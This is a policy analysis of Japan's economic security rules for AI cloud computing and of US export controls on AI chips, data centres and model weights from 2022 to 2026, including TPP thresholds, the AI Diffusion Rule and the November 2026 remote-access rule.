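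A recipient's duty in an emergency is vague. If the supply of cloud programs breaks down, the recipient must try to expand its capacity as far as its business conditions allow. The policy does not reserve computing power for the government or set an order of priority among customers.

To limit technology leakage, METI required recipients to have a system for controlling information about production, purchasing and their own technology. They also had to comply with the Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act (FEFTA), Japan's law on export control and investment screening. METI did not require specific checks on who rents the computers, although the US Commerce Department had proposed such checks on foreign cloud customers a week before METI revised its policy.

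METI assessed foreign control more by exposure to foreign law than by nationality. An applicant had to submit documents on its ownership and confirm that no foreign law, acting through its headquarters or its suppliers, currently threatened the supply or would expose technical information. METI's *Q&A (Cloud Programs)* (2024) adds that a company with operations in Japan could qualify even if it had a foreign backer or partner.

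An applicant that bought Nvidia chips therefore had to give this assurance about an American supplier whose sales to China BIS had restricted by letter 18 months earlier. The assurance was reasonable for Japan at the time, but BIS could make it out of date with another letter.

METI can enforce the promises. Recipients must report every year and get approval before they cut capacity or choose weaker hardware. METI can order changes to a plan or withdraw its approval, and NEDO, the state agency that pays the subsidies, can then recover money. None of these obligations concerns safety tests on the models that customers train.

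### What a bank has to report

The infrastructure rules could in principle cover AI models and foreign cloud services, because the Act counts both programs and physical machines as equipment. Suppose a designated bank plans to move its core deposit system to an American cloud, build a language model into the software that processes payments, and give its staff a chatbot for drafting emails.

The bank would probably have to report the move to the cloud, since the system that keeps its accounts running would then depend on the provider. It might also have to report the language model, if the payment software counts as important equipment and the model is a working part of it. The chatbot would normally fall outside the rules, even if it came from the same developer, because deposits and payments would continue without it. Any duty to report falls on the bank. The developer may have to supply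 information about itself and its subcontractors, but it doesn't need a licence to offer the model.

A government survey cited by METI found that about 63% of companies used cloud services for core business systems. The rules could therefore affect much of the foreign cloud business in Japan, though they apply only where a designated operator uses a cloud service for designated equipment. Nagino and Glosserman report that some regulators have asked operators to exclude Chinese and Russian companies from their supply chains. Excluding American cloud providers on the same grounds would be much harder because they hold so much of the market.

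The communications ministry also has a working group, outside the Act, on telecoms companies' use of public clouds. In May 2026 Sakura told the group in *Our Work on Public Cloud* (2026) that it does not look at customers' data even where it technically could.

The review covers the risk that someone abroad could use the equipment to disrupt a service. It is well suited to a cloud provider under the influence of a hostile state. It is less suited to a model that makes bad lending decisions, and it does not cover an attacker who uses a powerful model against a bank from outside, because the bank never installed that model.

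In 2026, cabinet committees in both houses of the Diet, Japan's parliament, passed resolutions that named Claude Mythos, a model that Anthropic had initially offered only to selected organisations because of its hacking ability. The committees asked the government to consider whether the infrastructure scheme was adequate against attacks with such models, according to the Cabinet Secretariat's *Deliberations on the Bill to Amend the Economic Security Promotion Act*. The economic security minister, Onoda Kimi, answered that reviewers would use information about software vulnerabilities from the national cybersecurity office and could recommend fixes after equipment was installed. She added that the government would also have to rely on other laws.

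Those other laws may matter more here. According to Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers, Japan's 2025 cyber defence legislation requires infrastructure operators to report security incidents, and the government may require technology vendors to prevent damage from flaws in their products.

### Secrets the government can share

Japan passed a separate law in May 2024, the *Act on the Protection and the Utilization of Critical Economic Security Information* (English text from Japanese Law Translation, 2024), and it took effect a year later. Ministries can classify unpublished information about essential services or the supply chains of critical products if disclosing it would damage national security. This includes information about weaknesses in those systems, related new technology, and some information from foreign governments. A classification lasts up to five years,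 and ministries can renew it for up to 30 years in total, or longer with Cabinet approval.

A ministry can share classified information with a company under contract, but only people with a security clearance may handle it. The law counts programs among critical products, so it could cover cloud services. If an ally warned Japan about a flaw in AI data centre hardware, for example, the government could classify the warning and share it only with cleared staff at the affected companies.

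The law gives AI companies no special role and is not a general system for protecting their trade secrets. A developer's model weights do not become classified just because they are valuable. Public evidence that AI developers use the clearance system is lacking so far. The system would be most useful to a company that works for the government or needs to see an ally's security information before joining a project.

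### The 2026 amendment

The original Act called for a review after three years. Prime Minister Takaichi ordered work on an amendment in November 2025 (Matsumoto, Suzuki and Ishikawa, 2025, *Moves Towards Amending the Economic Security Promotion Act from 2026*). The Cabinet approved a bill on 19 March 2026. The lower house changed it and passed it on 19 May, the upper house passed it on 10 June, and the government promulgated it on 17 June as Act No. 38.

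The amendment extends the supply provisions to services that a critical product needs to work, such as laying undersea cables or launching satellites. It also gives ministers a firmer basis for asking suppliers, customers and investors to cooperate when supply is at risk. The Cabinet Office's *Overview of the Amendments (Supply Chain Resilience)* (2026) mentions the closure, sale or relocation of a supplier as reasons for concern. If a subsidised GPU cloud company decided to sell its business, METI could therefore ask the parties to discuss alternatives. A purchase by a foreign investor could also come under FEFTA. The Diet revised FEFTA's screening rules in the same session, according to CISTEC's *Amendment of the Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act* (2026). The amendment's supply provisions must take effect by 17 December 2026.

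Medical care will become the sixteenth infrastructure sector by December 2027. The health ministry plans to begin with at least one hospital in each region and expand to every prefecture over about three years. Hospitals that use AI in essential systems could then face the same questions as the bank.

Another new scheme supports projects abroad that matter for security but may not make enough money to attract private investors. The state-owned Japan Bank for International Cooperation can take a subordinated stake, which means it absorbs losses first and receives profits last. The bank will keep these investments in a separate account, which doesn't have to break even.

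Whether the scheme will pay for AI data centres is less clear than early reports suggested. In February 2026, Jiji Press's *Japan to Promote Economic Security-Linked Biz Projects Abroad* (2026) reported that it would support "data centers essential to AI development". The enacted version covers international transport, facilities for important services, and the spread of important technology abroad. The Cabinet Office's *Overview of the Amendments (Overseas Projects)* (2026) lists ship refuelling bases, satellite ground equipment and open mobile networks as examples, but not data centres. A data centre could plausibly count as a facility for important services, but the government has to approve each project. The scheme must start by June 2027.

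The amendment also places an economic security think tank in the Research Institute of Economy, Trade and Industry, a public body linked to METI, and creates a council where officials and companies can discuss threats. The Cabinet Office is preparing a separate institute for technology strategy, and the upper house committee told the government to promptly consider merging it with the think tank.

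The lower house added a clause, effective on the day of promulgation, that requires the government to promptly review what further measures Japan needs and act on the results. The committees wanted this review to address attacks that involve advanced AI, so the Diet may return to the question soon.

### Notice before sensitive data moves

The government left one of the proposals closest to AI out of the 2026 amendment. The government's expert panel had recommended work on protecting sensitive personal data and on rules for data centre and cloud providers that handle large amounts of data, but Onoda told the Diet in April that the proposal needed more study.

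By October the government had a more definite plan, according to the Thai news site RYT9 (2026), citing the Japanese agency Kyodo. Organisations with large collections of sensitive personal data would have to notify the government before sharing it with a third party. The data would include medical records, locations, fingerprints and face-recognition data, genetic information, and financial transactions. The rule would apply to several hundred organisations, including banks and hospitals, and would also cover data they store with an outside cloud or data centre. Officials were considering a system to decide whether a transfer could go ahead, and the panel was due to discuss penalties for organisations that avoid reporting.

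This plan is not yet binding, and the government aims to submit a bill in 2027. If it passes in this form, a hospital might have to notify the government before giving patient records to an AI developer for training, or before moving them to a foreign cloud, even for purposes unrelated to AI. Unlike the computing subsidies, the rule would then affect what data developers can obtain.

Mimura (2026), in *Government to Create a Safety Certification for Data Centres and Cloud Services*, describes a planned certification scheme and a debate over excluding providers with links to China or Russia. The communications ministry has set up a panel on protecting telecoms data in the era of frontier AI. Akinai (2026), in *Communications Ministry Panel on Data Protection in Telecoms*, expects the panel to report around summer 2027.

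### AI governance or industrial policy

Japan presents the computing subsidies as AI policy. In April 2026, its national contact point added them to the OECD.AI Policy Navigator, an international database, under the title *METI Subsidies for AI Computational Resources under the Economic Security Promotion Act* (2026). There is a reasonable case for this view. Few countries can control the leading models directly, so deciding who gets affordable computing power at home may be one of the strongest tools they have. METI also attached conditions that last for years, and it can recover money from companies that break them.

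The government is also creating demand for domestic services. In March 2026 the Digital Agency formally chose Sakura as a provider for the government cloud, alongside four American companies, Jiji Press reported in *Sakura Internet Formally Selected as "Govt Cloud" Provider*. SAKURA internet (2026) says it first had to meet 305 technical requirements. The agency has also begun testing Japanese language models on a domestic cloud, according to its *Government AI GENAI Starts Trial Use of Domestic Foundation Models*.

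However, a developer can avoid the subsidy conditions by using its own chips or renting from Google. METI has even paid for developers to rent from Google through GENIAC, its separate programme for model developers, which began in February 2024. The first round covered the cost of computing only on Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure, but later rounds allowed any provider. Akimoto also describes a plan for more than 10 trillion yen of public support for AI and chips by the 2030 financial year, under other legislation, and the 72.5 billion yen is less than 1% of that amount.

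The record up to December 2026 fits industrial policy better. The Act's compulsory parts have had little visible effect on AI, and the part that has clearly changed what AI companies do is voluntary. That part has helped decide which companies in Japan can offer large amounts of computing power and at what price, but it has not set rules for how models built with that computing power should behave.

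METI could partly change this without going back to the Diet, since it can revise its own policy on cloud programs, as it did in 2024. But Article 5 of the Act limits regulation to the minimum necessary, and Onoda repeated that principle to the upper house in June 2026. METI could probably justify asking subsidised companies to check foreign customers or protect the weights stored on their machines, because leakage is already one of its concerns. A requirement to test models for dangerous behaviour would be harder to justify as a way to secure the supply of cloud software, and would fit more naturally under the AI Promotion Act.

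## October 2022 to May 2025: US controls on chips, data centres and model weights

The computers that Japan subsidised ran mostly on Nvidia chips, and by then the US government was deciding which other countries could buy those chips. On 7 October 2022, about six weeks after its letters to Nvidia and AMD, BIS put the same restriction into a general rule. Exporters now needed a licence to send the most capable AI chips, or computers containing them, to China. The rule also covered machines for making advanced chips. According to BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which revised the rule a year later, China could use AI models trained on such chips to design weapons and speed up military decisions. Listing the chips for export control also made them critical technology for CFIUS filings.

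The 2022 rule covered a chip only if it reached 4,800 on a measure of computing speed and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. The speed of data exchange mattered because developers split the training of a large model across thousands of chips, which constantly send each other partial results.

### Measuring a chip

In 2023 BIS renamed its measure of speed "total processing performance" (TPP) and defined it as follows:

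TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is how many trillion multiply-accumulate steps a chip can do per second. Each step multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third, and these steps make up most of the work in running a neural network. The industry counts each step as two operations, so datasheet speeds already include the factor of 2. In practice, the TPP is the datasheet speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number.

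The score includes bit length because a chip can do more operations per second on shorter numbers. A chip that does 300 trillion operations per second at 16 bits and 600 trillion at 8 bits scores 4,800 at either length. BIS uses the highest score a chip can reach, but ignores the higher speeds that manufacturers quote for data with many zeros.

Nvidia's A100 is just above the line and its H20, a later chip for the Chinese market, is well below it:

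- **A100:** 312 trillion operations per second × 16 bits = 4,992
- **H20:** 148 trillion operations per second × 16 bits = 2,368

The A100 exchanged data at exactly 600 gigabytes per second, so it met both conditions of the 2022 controls. Nvidia responded with the A800, which had the same computing speed but links of 400 gigabytes per second. It also slowed the links on its faster H100 to make the H800. Nvidia could legally sell both new chips to China without a licence. The Chinese company DeepSeek later reported that it trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, so the slower links did not prevent serious AI work.

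BIS closed this route in October 2023. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, BIS dropped the link-speed condition that Nvidia had designed its Chinese products around. BIS also added a test of performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip in square millimetres. Without that test, a buyer could have replaced one restricted chip with several smaller ones. For example, a chip with a TPP of 1,600 and an area of 250 square millimetres has a density of 6.4. Three of these chips have the same total TPP as one chip at the 4,800 threshold, so BIS put both kinds of chip in the same class.

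| TPP | Performance density | Treatment of a data-centre chip under the 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any | Licence needed; BIS presumes it will refuse sales to China |
| 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | Same |
| 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 | Exporter may ship to China if BIS does not object within 25 days of notice |
| 1,600 to 4,800 | 3.2 to 5.92 | Same |

The H20 falls outside all four rows. Its TPP is 32 points short of the third row, and its density of about 2.9 (2,368 divided by 814 square millimetres) is too low for the second and fourth. It also has faster memory than the H100, which helps a chip to run models after training. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20, or chips with similar memory or link speeds, to China. The January 2026 BIS rule for China, BIS (2026), still uses TPP, alongside memory bandwidth.

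By the four tests, the chip rules were binding and changed conduct, since Nvidia redesigned its products twice to fit the published limits. They did less to achieve what BIS wanted, because each redesign allowed some useful computing power to keep reaching China.

Companies had only a limited chance to object beforehand. BIS consulted its technical advisers in 2022, but brought the rule into force before asking for public comments. It received 43 relevant submissions, and some commenters complained that only a few specialists could understand the rule. BIS disagreed, but simplified the calculations. It told those who wanted more time that a six-month delay would have let Chinese buyers stockpile equipment.

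### Chips made outside the US

Nvidia designs its chips in California, but the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of them, so a chip can go from the factory to the customer without entering the US. BIS can still control it under a foreign direct product rule. The rule covers a foreign-made chip, even one with no American parts, if the chip meets the performance thresholds, the exporter knows that it is going to a restricted destination, and either the chip or the essential equipment in the factory that made it is a product of certain American technology or software.

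Nearly every factory that can make advanced chips uses American equipment. A Chinese company that designs its own AI chip above the thresholds therefore can't simply hire TSMC to make it.

The 2023 revision also extended the licence requirement to any company headquartered in China, wherever it operates, after BIS saw reports of Chinese companies buying chips through foreign subsidiaries and using data centres abroad. A Chinese cloud provider's subsidiary in Singapore now needed the same permission as its parent in Shanghai. The revision extended the requirement to exports to a few dozen other countries, including the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia, on the grounds that chips might go from there to China. BIS would normally approve sales to non-Chinese buyers in these countries, but the sales now had to wait for its decision.

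### Microsoft, G42 and the terms of a licence

Both Gulf states wanted to build large AI data centres, and the licence requirement gave the US government influence over how they did so. The first prominent case involved G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company that runs data centres. The UAE's national security adviser oversees the company.

Bloomberg Law's *G42 Made Secret Pact to Divest From China Before Microsoft Deal* (2024) reported that G42 negotiated with BIS in 2023 and agreed to reduce its presence in China, with possible punitive measures if it did not. In April 2024, Microsoft announced that it would invest $1.5 billion in G42. Associated Press' *Microsoft invests $1.5 billion in Emirati AI company G42* (2024) reported that Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, would join G42's board.

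The two companies also signed what they called an Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement. Microsoft (2024) described it as binding and said the companies had developed it in close consultation with both governments. In it, the companies promised to comply with American and international rules on trade, security, responsible AI and business integrity, and to make their shared infrastructure more secure. They did not publish the detailed terms.

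According to press reports in December 2024, the US licensed exports of advanced chips to a data centre that Microsoft ran in the UAE, on the condition that Microsoft kept out certain people, including those working for organisations with headquarters in China. Control over the chips therefore allowed the US government to set rules for staff in a building in another country.

G42's retreat from China seems to be a clear case of a company changing its conduct under an economic security law, though Microsoft's money was presumably a reason too. But the terms were negotiated privately, so G42's competitors and customers could not know what it had promised or object to it. The conditions mostly addressed the risk that China would gain access to the technology. Limits on how G42 used AI at home depended on the general promise of responsible use.

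In September 2024 the American and Emirati presidents met and their governments agreed to cooperate on AI, according to CSIS's *The United Arab Emirates’ AI Ambitions*. In October, BIS turned the approach into a programme that let data centres in countries where chip exports required a licence apply to become "validated end users". Those that met the security conditions could receive chips without a separate licence for each order.

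### The AI Diffusion Rule

On 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the Commerce Department released a rule that extended this system to the whole world. Its title was BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), but it is better known as the AI Diffusion Rule. Exporters would need a licence to send leading AI chips to any country. BIS then relaxed this requirement according to the destination:

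| Destination | Treatment of leading chips |
|---|---|
| 18 allies and partners, such as Japan, the UK, Germany and Taiwan | No licence needed if the buyer's headquarters is in this group or the US, and it certifies how it will use the chips |
| Most other countries, including India, Poland, Switzerland and the UAE | Approval presumed up to a national cap; other routes for small orders and approved companies |
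| Macau and countries under a US arms embargo, including China | Refusal presumed, as before |

BIS expressed the caps in TPP, which makes them hard to picture. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800 (989 trillion operations per second × 16 bits), so the limits for the middle group convert as follows:

| Route | Limit in TPP | Approximate number of H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders, per company per year | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
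| National cap, 2025 to 2027 | 790 million | 50,000 |
| National cap with government assurances | Up to 1,580 million | 100,000 |
| Approved company in one country, end of 2025 | 1,582.5 million | 100,000 |
| Approved company in one country, 2027 | 5,064 million | 320,000 |

A company such as G42 could apply for approval in one country at a time, if its government had an arrangement with the US. Companies headquartered in the US or one of the 18 allies could instead apply for a single approval to build data centres almost anywhere. They could put no more than 25% of their AI computing power outside the allied group, and no more than 7% in any one country there. American companies also had to keep at least half of theirs in the US. An American cloud company with the equivalent of a million H100s could therefore have put up to 250,000 in the middle group, with at most 70,000 in the UAE.

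Approved data centres had to meet the security controls of FedRAMP High, the standard for cloud services that hold the US government's most sensitive unclassified data, and an independent assessor had to certify this every year. Server areas could not have windows, and each centre needed either a round-the-clock guard patrol or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response time. Operators had to stop relying on advanced Chinese chips and networking equipment, refuse unescorted access to anyone who had worked for the Chinese government or military, and report their chip inventories twice a year. Applicants for approval in a single country had to explain how they would show that chips had not moved, and BIS suggested measuring how long a signal took to reach a nearby secure server.

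These obligations would have made BIS something close to an international regulator of AI data centres. They included a ban on using the chips for censorship or unlawful surveillance, which went well beyond keeping hardware away from China.

### The first control on model weights

The same rule created the first US export control on model weights, which covered unpublished models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* explains that BIS used computing power as a proxy for what a model could do. The Treasury's outbound investment rule, which took effect the same month, also used training compute. BIS worried most about theft, because thieves can copy weights and send them anywhere instantly.

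Exporting such weights would require a licence for every country, and BIS would presume refusal if the recipient's headquarters was outside the US and the 18 allies. However, companies headquartered in those countries could receive the weights without a licence and store them almost anywhere except China and other embargoed countries, if the facility met certain security standards. BIS imposed no new restrictions on customers who used a model through an app or an API, and said that controlling where weights were stored would let people around the world keep using the most advanced models.

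The control also applied to some weights produced abroad. A Swiss company that trained a model above the threshold on Nvidia chips in Zurich would have needed an American licence to send the weights to its own data centre in Singapore.

How hard was it to reach 10<sup>26</sup> operations? Suppose a developer had 20,000 H100s, the leading chip in wide use at the time:

1. Each H100 can do at most 989 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, so 20,000 of them can do about 1.98 × 10<sup>19</sup>.
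2. Running at that speed without a break, they would take about 5.06 million seconds, or 59 days.
3. Real training is slower because chips wait for data and for each other. Meta reported getting roughly 40% of peak speed when it trained Llama 3. At 40%, the run would take about 146 days, or nearly five months.

This assumes that no time is lost to breakdowns and that every operation counts equally. Training with 8-bit numbers could cut the time by up to half. A cluster of 100,000 H100s, such as the one xAI built in Memphis, would need about a month.

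The same arithmetic shows a weakness in the national caps. BIS wrote that the caps would let countries in the middle group develop any model short of the frontier. A company limited to small orders could buy 1,700 H100s in a year, which would take almost five years to reach the threshold. But 50,000 H100s could reach it in two months at 40% of peak speed. The cap would keep a country below the threshold only if BIS spread the licences over several buyers. Approved companies faced a separate ban on training models above the threshold in these countries, and BIS probably also expected the frontier to have advanced by 2027.

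BIS expected the threshold to rise too. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* notes that the control did not cover a closed model less powerful than the best open-weight model, even if training the closed model had used more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. That made sense, since there is little point in guarding a model when anyone can download the weights of a better one. The exemption would have been awkward to apply, however, because BIS defined it by the number of operations a developer would need to match the best open model, and that number falls as training methods improve.

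### Objections and replies

ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* reports that many American technology companies had warned BIS that the rule would disrupt and harm them. Nvidia argued that it would restrict technology already common in gaming computers and weaken the American lead in AI. Oracle, which rents out computing power, predicted that the rule would give much of the world market to Chinese competitors.

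Allied governments objected to the ranking of countries. Only 10 of the EU's 27 members were in the top group, although the EU is a single market. The European Commission said that EU countries were an economic opportunity for the US, not a security risk.

Microsoft's objection was narrower. In February 2025 Smith asked the new administration to keep the security standards but drop the numerical caps. He argued that customers in countries such as Poland and India would no longer be sure of getting enough American computing power and would turn to China instead. Cloud customers plan many years ahead, but BIS had set the national caps only until 2027.

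BIS had answered some of these points in advance. It argued that exporting advanced models, or the means to make them, carried some risk of theft or diversion even with a trustworthy buyer in an allied country. It also pointed to the exceptions for small orders, and a government could double its national cap by giving assurances. Supporters added that Chinese manufacturers could not yet make enough advanced chips to replace American ones. Anthropic, which uses chips but does not sell them, supported the rule and wanted to lower the amount that could be bought without a licence.

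The security standards seem easier to defend than the caps because they addressed diversion directly and Microsoft was willing to accept them. The caps would have affected buyers who posed no particular risk and given countries a reason to find other suppliers. But without the caps, the US would have had less leverage to get assurances from governments.

*The Open Weight Paradox*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, called the weight control "largely symbolic" because the rule exempted published weights, as US export law already did for most published software. But the essay understates how much the control would have affected the leading American laboratories, which kept the weights of their best models secret and had no intention of publishing them.

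### Rescission by press release

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Commerce Department announced it was rescinding the AI Diffusion Rule. BIS argued in *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) that the rule would have stifled American innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". Jeffrey Kessler, who headed BIS, told enforcement staff not to enforce it. BIS promised a formal regulation and a replacement, but Baker McKenzie noted in *BIS Begins Rescinding AI Diffusion Rule and Issues Guidance on Huawei ICs* that BIS did not say when the replacement would come or what it would contain.

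As of July 2026, more than a year later, the Federal Register's record of BIS's 2025 rule listed no rescission. The law firm Mayer Brown, in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), still described the rule as subject to a policy of non-enforcement. BIS had in effect removed the first control on model weights without issuing the formal regulation it had promised. The older chip controls stayed in force, including the 2023 licence requirement for the Gulf.

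The AI Diffusion Rule therefore fails the first of the four tests. No company had to comply with it, though some surely spent money preparing.

### The weight security that labs did not have to adopt

The rule's most detailed requirements for AI developers concerned the protection of weights. A company storing controlled weights abroad under the main licence exception would have had to meet these standards by January 2026:

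- It would keep the weights on dedicated devices that no other organisation used.
- It would review every interface through which someone could reach the weights, directly or indirectly, decide how much data that interface needed to send out, and enforce that limit.
- If the limit still allowed someone to extract the weights within six months, the interface could offer only narrow functions, such as answering a user's questions.
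- It would vet staff with access and run a programme to detect insider threats.

The six-month test is hard to meet. A model with 500 billion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, takes up a terabyte, and copying that much data in six months requires only about 63 kilobytes per second, far less than a home internet connection can carry. Almost any ordinary file access by an engineer would be faster than that, so a company would have had to redesign how its staff worked with the weights.

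No US law then required developers to take any of these security measures. President Biden's 2023 executive order had required developers to report how they protected their model weights, but it set no security standard, and President Trump had revoked it. Trade secret law let a company sue over stolen weights but did not require it to protect them. The EU's AI Act required adequate cybersecurity for the most capable general-purpose models, but that requirement was much less specific than these measures and did not apply until August 2025. Some laboratories had made voluntary commitments, which they could change.

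Even if fully enforced, the rule would not have covered weights that stayed in the US. Moving weights between two US data centres is not an export, so a developer that kept every copy in Virginia could have stored them on a shared server without breaking the rule. BIS expected many developers to need copies abroad to serve foreign customers well, and the law would have protected those copies better than the ones in the US.

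## May 2025 to December 2026: chip licences, remote access and protection of weights

After dropping the AI Diffusion Rule, the Commerce Department did not replace it with another worldwide rule. For the next eighteen months it decided licence by licence who could have the best American chips, often on terms it kept private. In November 2026 BIS went back to general rules, but on the narrower subject of Chinese companies that rent American chips in other countries.

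The older chip rules applied throughout, though some exporters seem to have doubted this. BIS had to issue guidance on 31 May 2026 confirming that a sale to a company with a Chinese parent needs a licence wherever the buyer is located, as Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* explains. BIS had stopped enforcing only the requirements that the Diffusion Rule added, and the rule on Chinese parents was older.

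### The Gulf agreements

Saudi Arabia and the UAE therefore still needed licences. In Abu Dhabi on 15 May 2025, two days after the Commerce Department announced the rescission, President Trump unveiled a 5-gigawatt AI campus that G42 would build. Reuters reported a preliminary understanding that the UAE could import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, a fifth of them for G42 and the rest for American companies operating there. In return, the UAE promised to pay for data centres in the US at least as large as those in the UAE, and to bring its rules against diverting technology closer to American ones.

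The licences came later and covered far fewer chips. Microsoft said it received one in September 2025 for its own data centres in the UAE. In November the Commerce Department approved sales to G42 and to Humain, an AI company owned by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund. The approvals used different units, but they can be compared using TPP, the BIS measure of a chip's computing speed. An A100 has a TPP of 4,992, an H100 about 15,800, and a GB300, from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, at least about 40,000.

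| Buyer | Approved amount | Approximate number of H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, in the UAE | Equivalent of 60,400 A100s | 19,000 |
| G42 | Equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s | At least 88,000 |
| Humain | Equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s | At least 88,000 |

A company with 88,000 H100s running at 40% of peak speed could perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the Diffusion Rule's threshold for controlling model weights, in about a month. The rule's basic cap for the whole UAE was about 50,000 H100s over three years, although approved companies could have had more.

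The Commerce Department said that G42 and Humain had to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements" and that BIS would monitor them, but the department did not publish the requirements. The Diffusion Rule's security standards were public, and the rule required outside checks. Humain's competitors can't tell whether they face the same conditions, and outsiders can't tell whether BIS inspects the sites or relies on the companies' own reports.

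These licences were binding and affected what companies did. Nvidia and Humain had announced a first sale of 18,000 GB300s in May, but Humain had to wait six months for approval. The licences mainly addressed the risk that chips or computing power would reach China, and the published terms did not cover the models the two Gulf companies might train for themselves.

### Selling chips to China

The terms for chip sales to China itself changed more often. Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion after the US government began to require a licence for the H20 in April 2025. In July the government told Nvidia that it would grant licences, and in August Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from licensed chip sales to China.

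That payment had no obvious legal basis. The Export Control Reform Act prohibits BIS from charging a fee for a licence application, and the Constitution bars taxes on exports. Nvidia told investors that month that the government had not put the arrangement into a regulation. The payment mattered little in the end because Chinese regulators questioned Nvidia about the H20's security and discouraged companies from buying it. Nvidia sold only about $50 million of H20s in the quarter that ended in October.

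President Trump then went further in December 2025, and said Nvidia could sell the H200, a much faster chip, to approved Chinese customers. BIS put this into a rule that took effect on 15 January 2026. Its policy for chips of this class had been to presume refusal. It now considers each application case by case, as Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains, if the application meets a set of conditions:

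- **Speed:** The chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 has about 15,800 and 4,800, so it qualifies. Blackwell chips do not.
- **Volume:** Shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of the amount shipped for use in the US.
- **Testing:** A laboratory in the US must check the chips. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the lab can't be under Chinese control, and it can test a sample that it picks from each batch.
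- **Security:** The buyer must protect the chips physically and screen its own customers, so that nobody can use the chips remotely without authorisation.

The volume condition still allowed large sales to China. If Nvidia had shipped a million H200s to American customers, it could send 500,000 to China. American companies had been buying the H200 since 2024 and were moving on to the newer Blackwell chips, so these exports would do little to reduce their supply.

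The testing requirement also solved the payment problem. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, but the testing laboratory has to be in the US, so the chips enter the US on their way to China. In the same week as the rule, the government imposed a 25% tariff on imports of chips with the same performance, which let it legally collect its share as an import tax.

The laboratory can confirm that a chip is no faster than the exporter says, but it can't check what happens to the chip in China, where BIS depends largely on the buyer's own procedures. By November 2026 the administration had approved very large sales to Chinese companies, according to documents described in *Trump Just Got Handed a Warning From Both Parties* (Nash, 2026).

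BIS also relaxed other controls while Washington and Beijing negotiated over trade. In September 2025 it extended its restrictions on listed companies to subsidiaries in which they held at least a 50% stake. In November it suspended that rule until 9 November 2026 (Federal Register, 2025). A Chinese subsidiary could reasonably conclude that its legal position depended on the trade talks.

### Why renting a chip was not an export

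A Chinese developer didn't need any of these licences if it used the chips abroad. BIS had advised in a January 2009 letter that a company does not export anything to customers by letting them use its computers over a network. The provider sends no hardware, and a customer who moves controlled data across a border is the exporter. A 2011 opinion applied the same reasoning to staff, so a provider didn't need a deemed export licence for a foreign administrator working on its network. In 2014 BIS reached a similar view of software that customers use online but can't download.

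The opinions made sense for the cloud services of the time, which mostly stored files and ran business software. They also meant US export controls did not stop data centres from renting chips to customers who could not legally buy them, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*.

A case that the Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 shows how this worked:

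1. Nvidia sold chips to a server maker, which was free to buy them.
2. The server maker sold 32 racks, with about 2,300 Blackwell chips, to the Indonesian telecoms company Indosat. Indonesia was not then on the list of countries that needed a licence.
3. Indosat put the racks in a data centre in Jakarta and rented them to INF Tech, a Shanghai AI company.

Because the 2023 rule depends on where a company is headquartered, INF Tech could not have bought the chips for its own building in Indonesia, but it did not buy them. The Journal also reported in 2026 that ByteDance, TikTok's owner, planned to use about 36,000 Blackwell chips in Malaysia through a cloud company there. That is roughly the number covered by G42's whole licence.

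BIS had tried to narrow the gap in May 2025. On the day it announced the end of the Diffusion Rule, it warned exporters that they might need a licence if they knew a foreign cloud company would use their chips to train models for Chinese military or weapons purposes. The warning did not cover ordinary commercial training.

Congress considered changing the law instead. The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS control foreign adversaries' access to listed items over a network, much as it controls shipments. The House of Representatives passed one version in 2024 and another in January 2026, the latter by 369 votes to 22. That bill then went to the Senate Banking Committee and had not become law when BIS acted in November.

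### The November 2026 rule

The rule came just after a scandal at Nvidia. The company's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in November over a relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that American officials think may have supplied China with Nvidia chips. He had returned to the job by the end of the month. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, calls the rule the government's first policy response. BIS filed it on 16 November, and it took effect on publication three days later.

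The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) uses the term "Super Intelligence" where earlier rules used "artificial intelligence", because of a presidential order on terminology, but its controls apply to familiar chips.

It adds a licence requirement for sending advanced chips to any data centre outside the US if the exporter knows that the centre will provide a "significant" amount of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo, or to their subsidiaries. "Significant" means more than 12 million TPP, or about 760 H100s. In US export law, knowledge includes being aware that something is highly probable, so an exporter can't protect itself by not asking. BIS will decide applications case by case.

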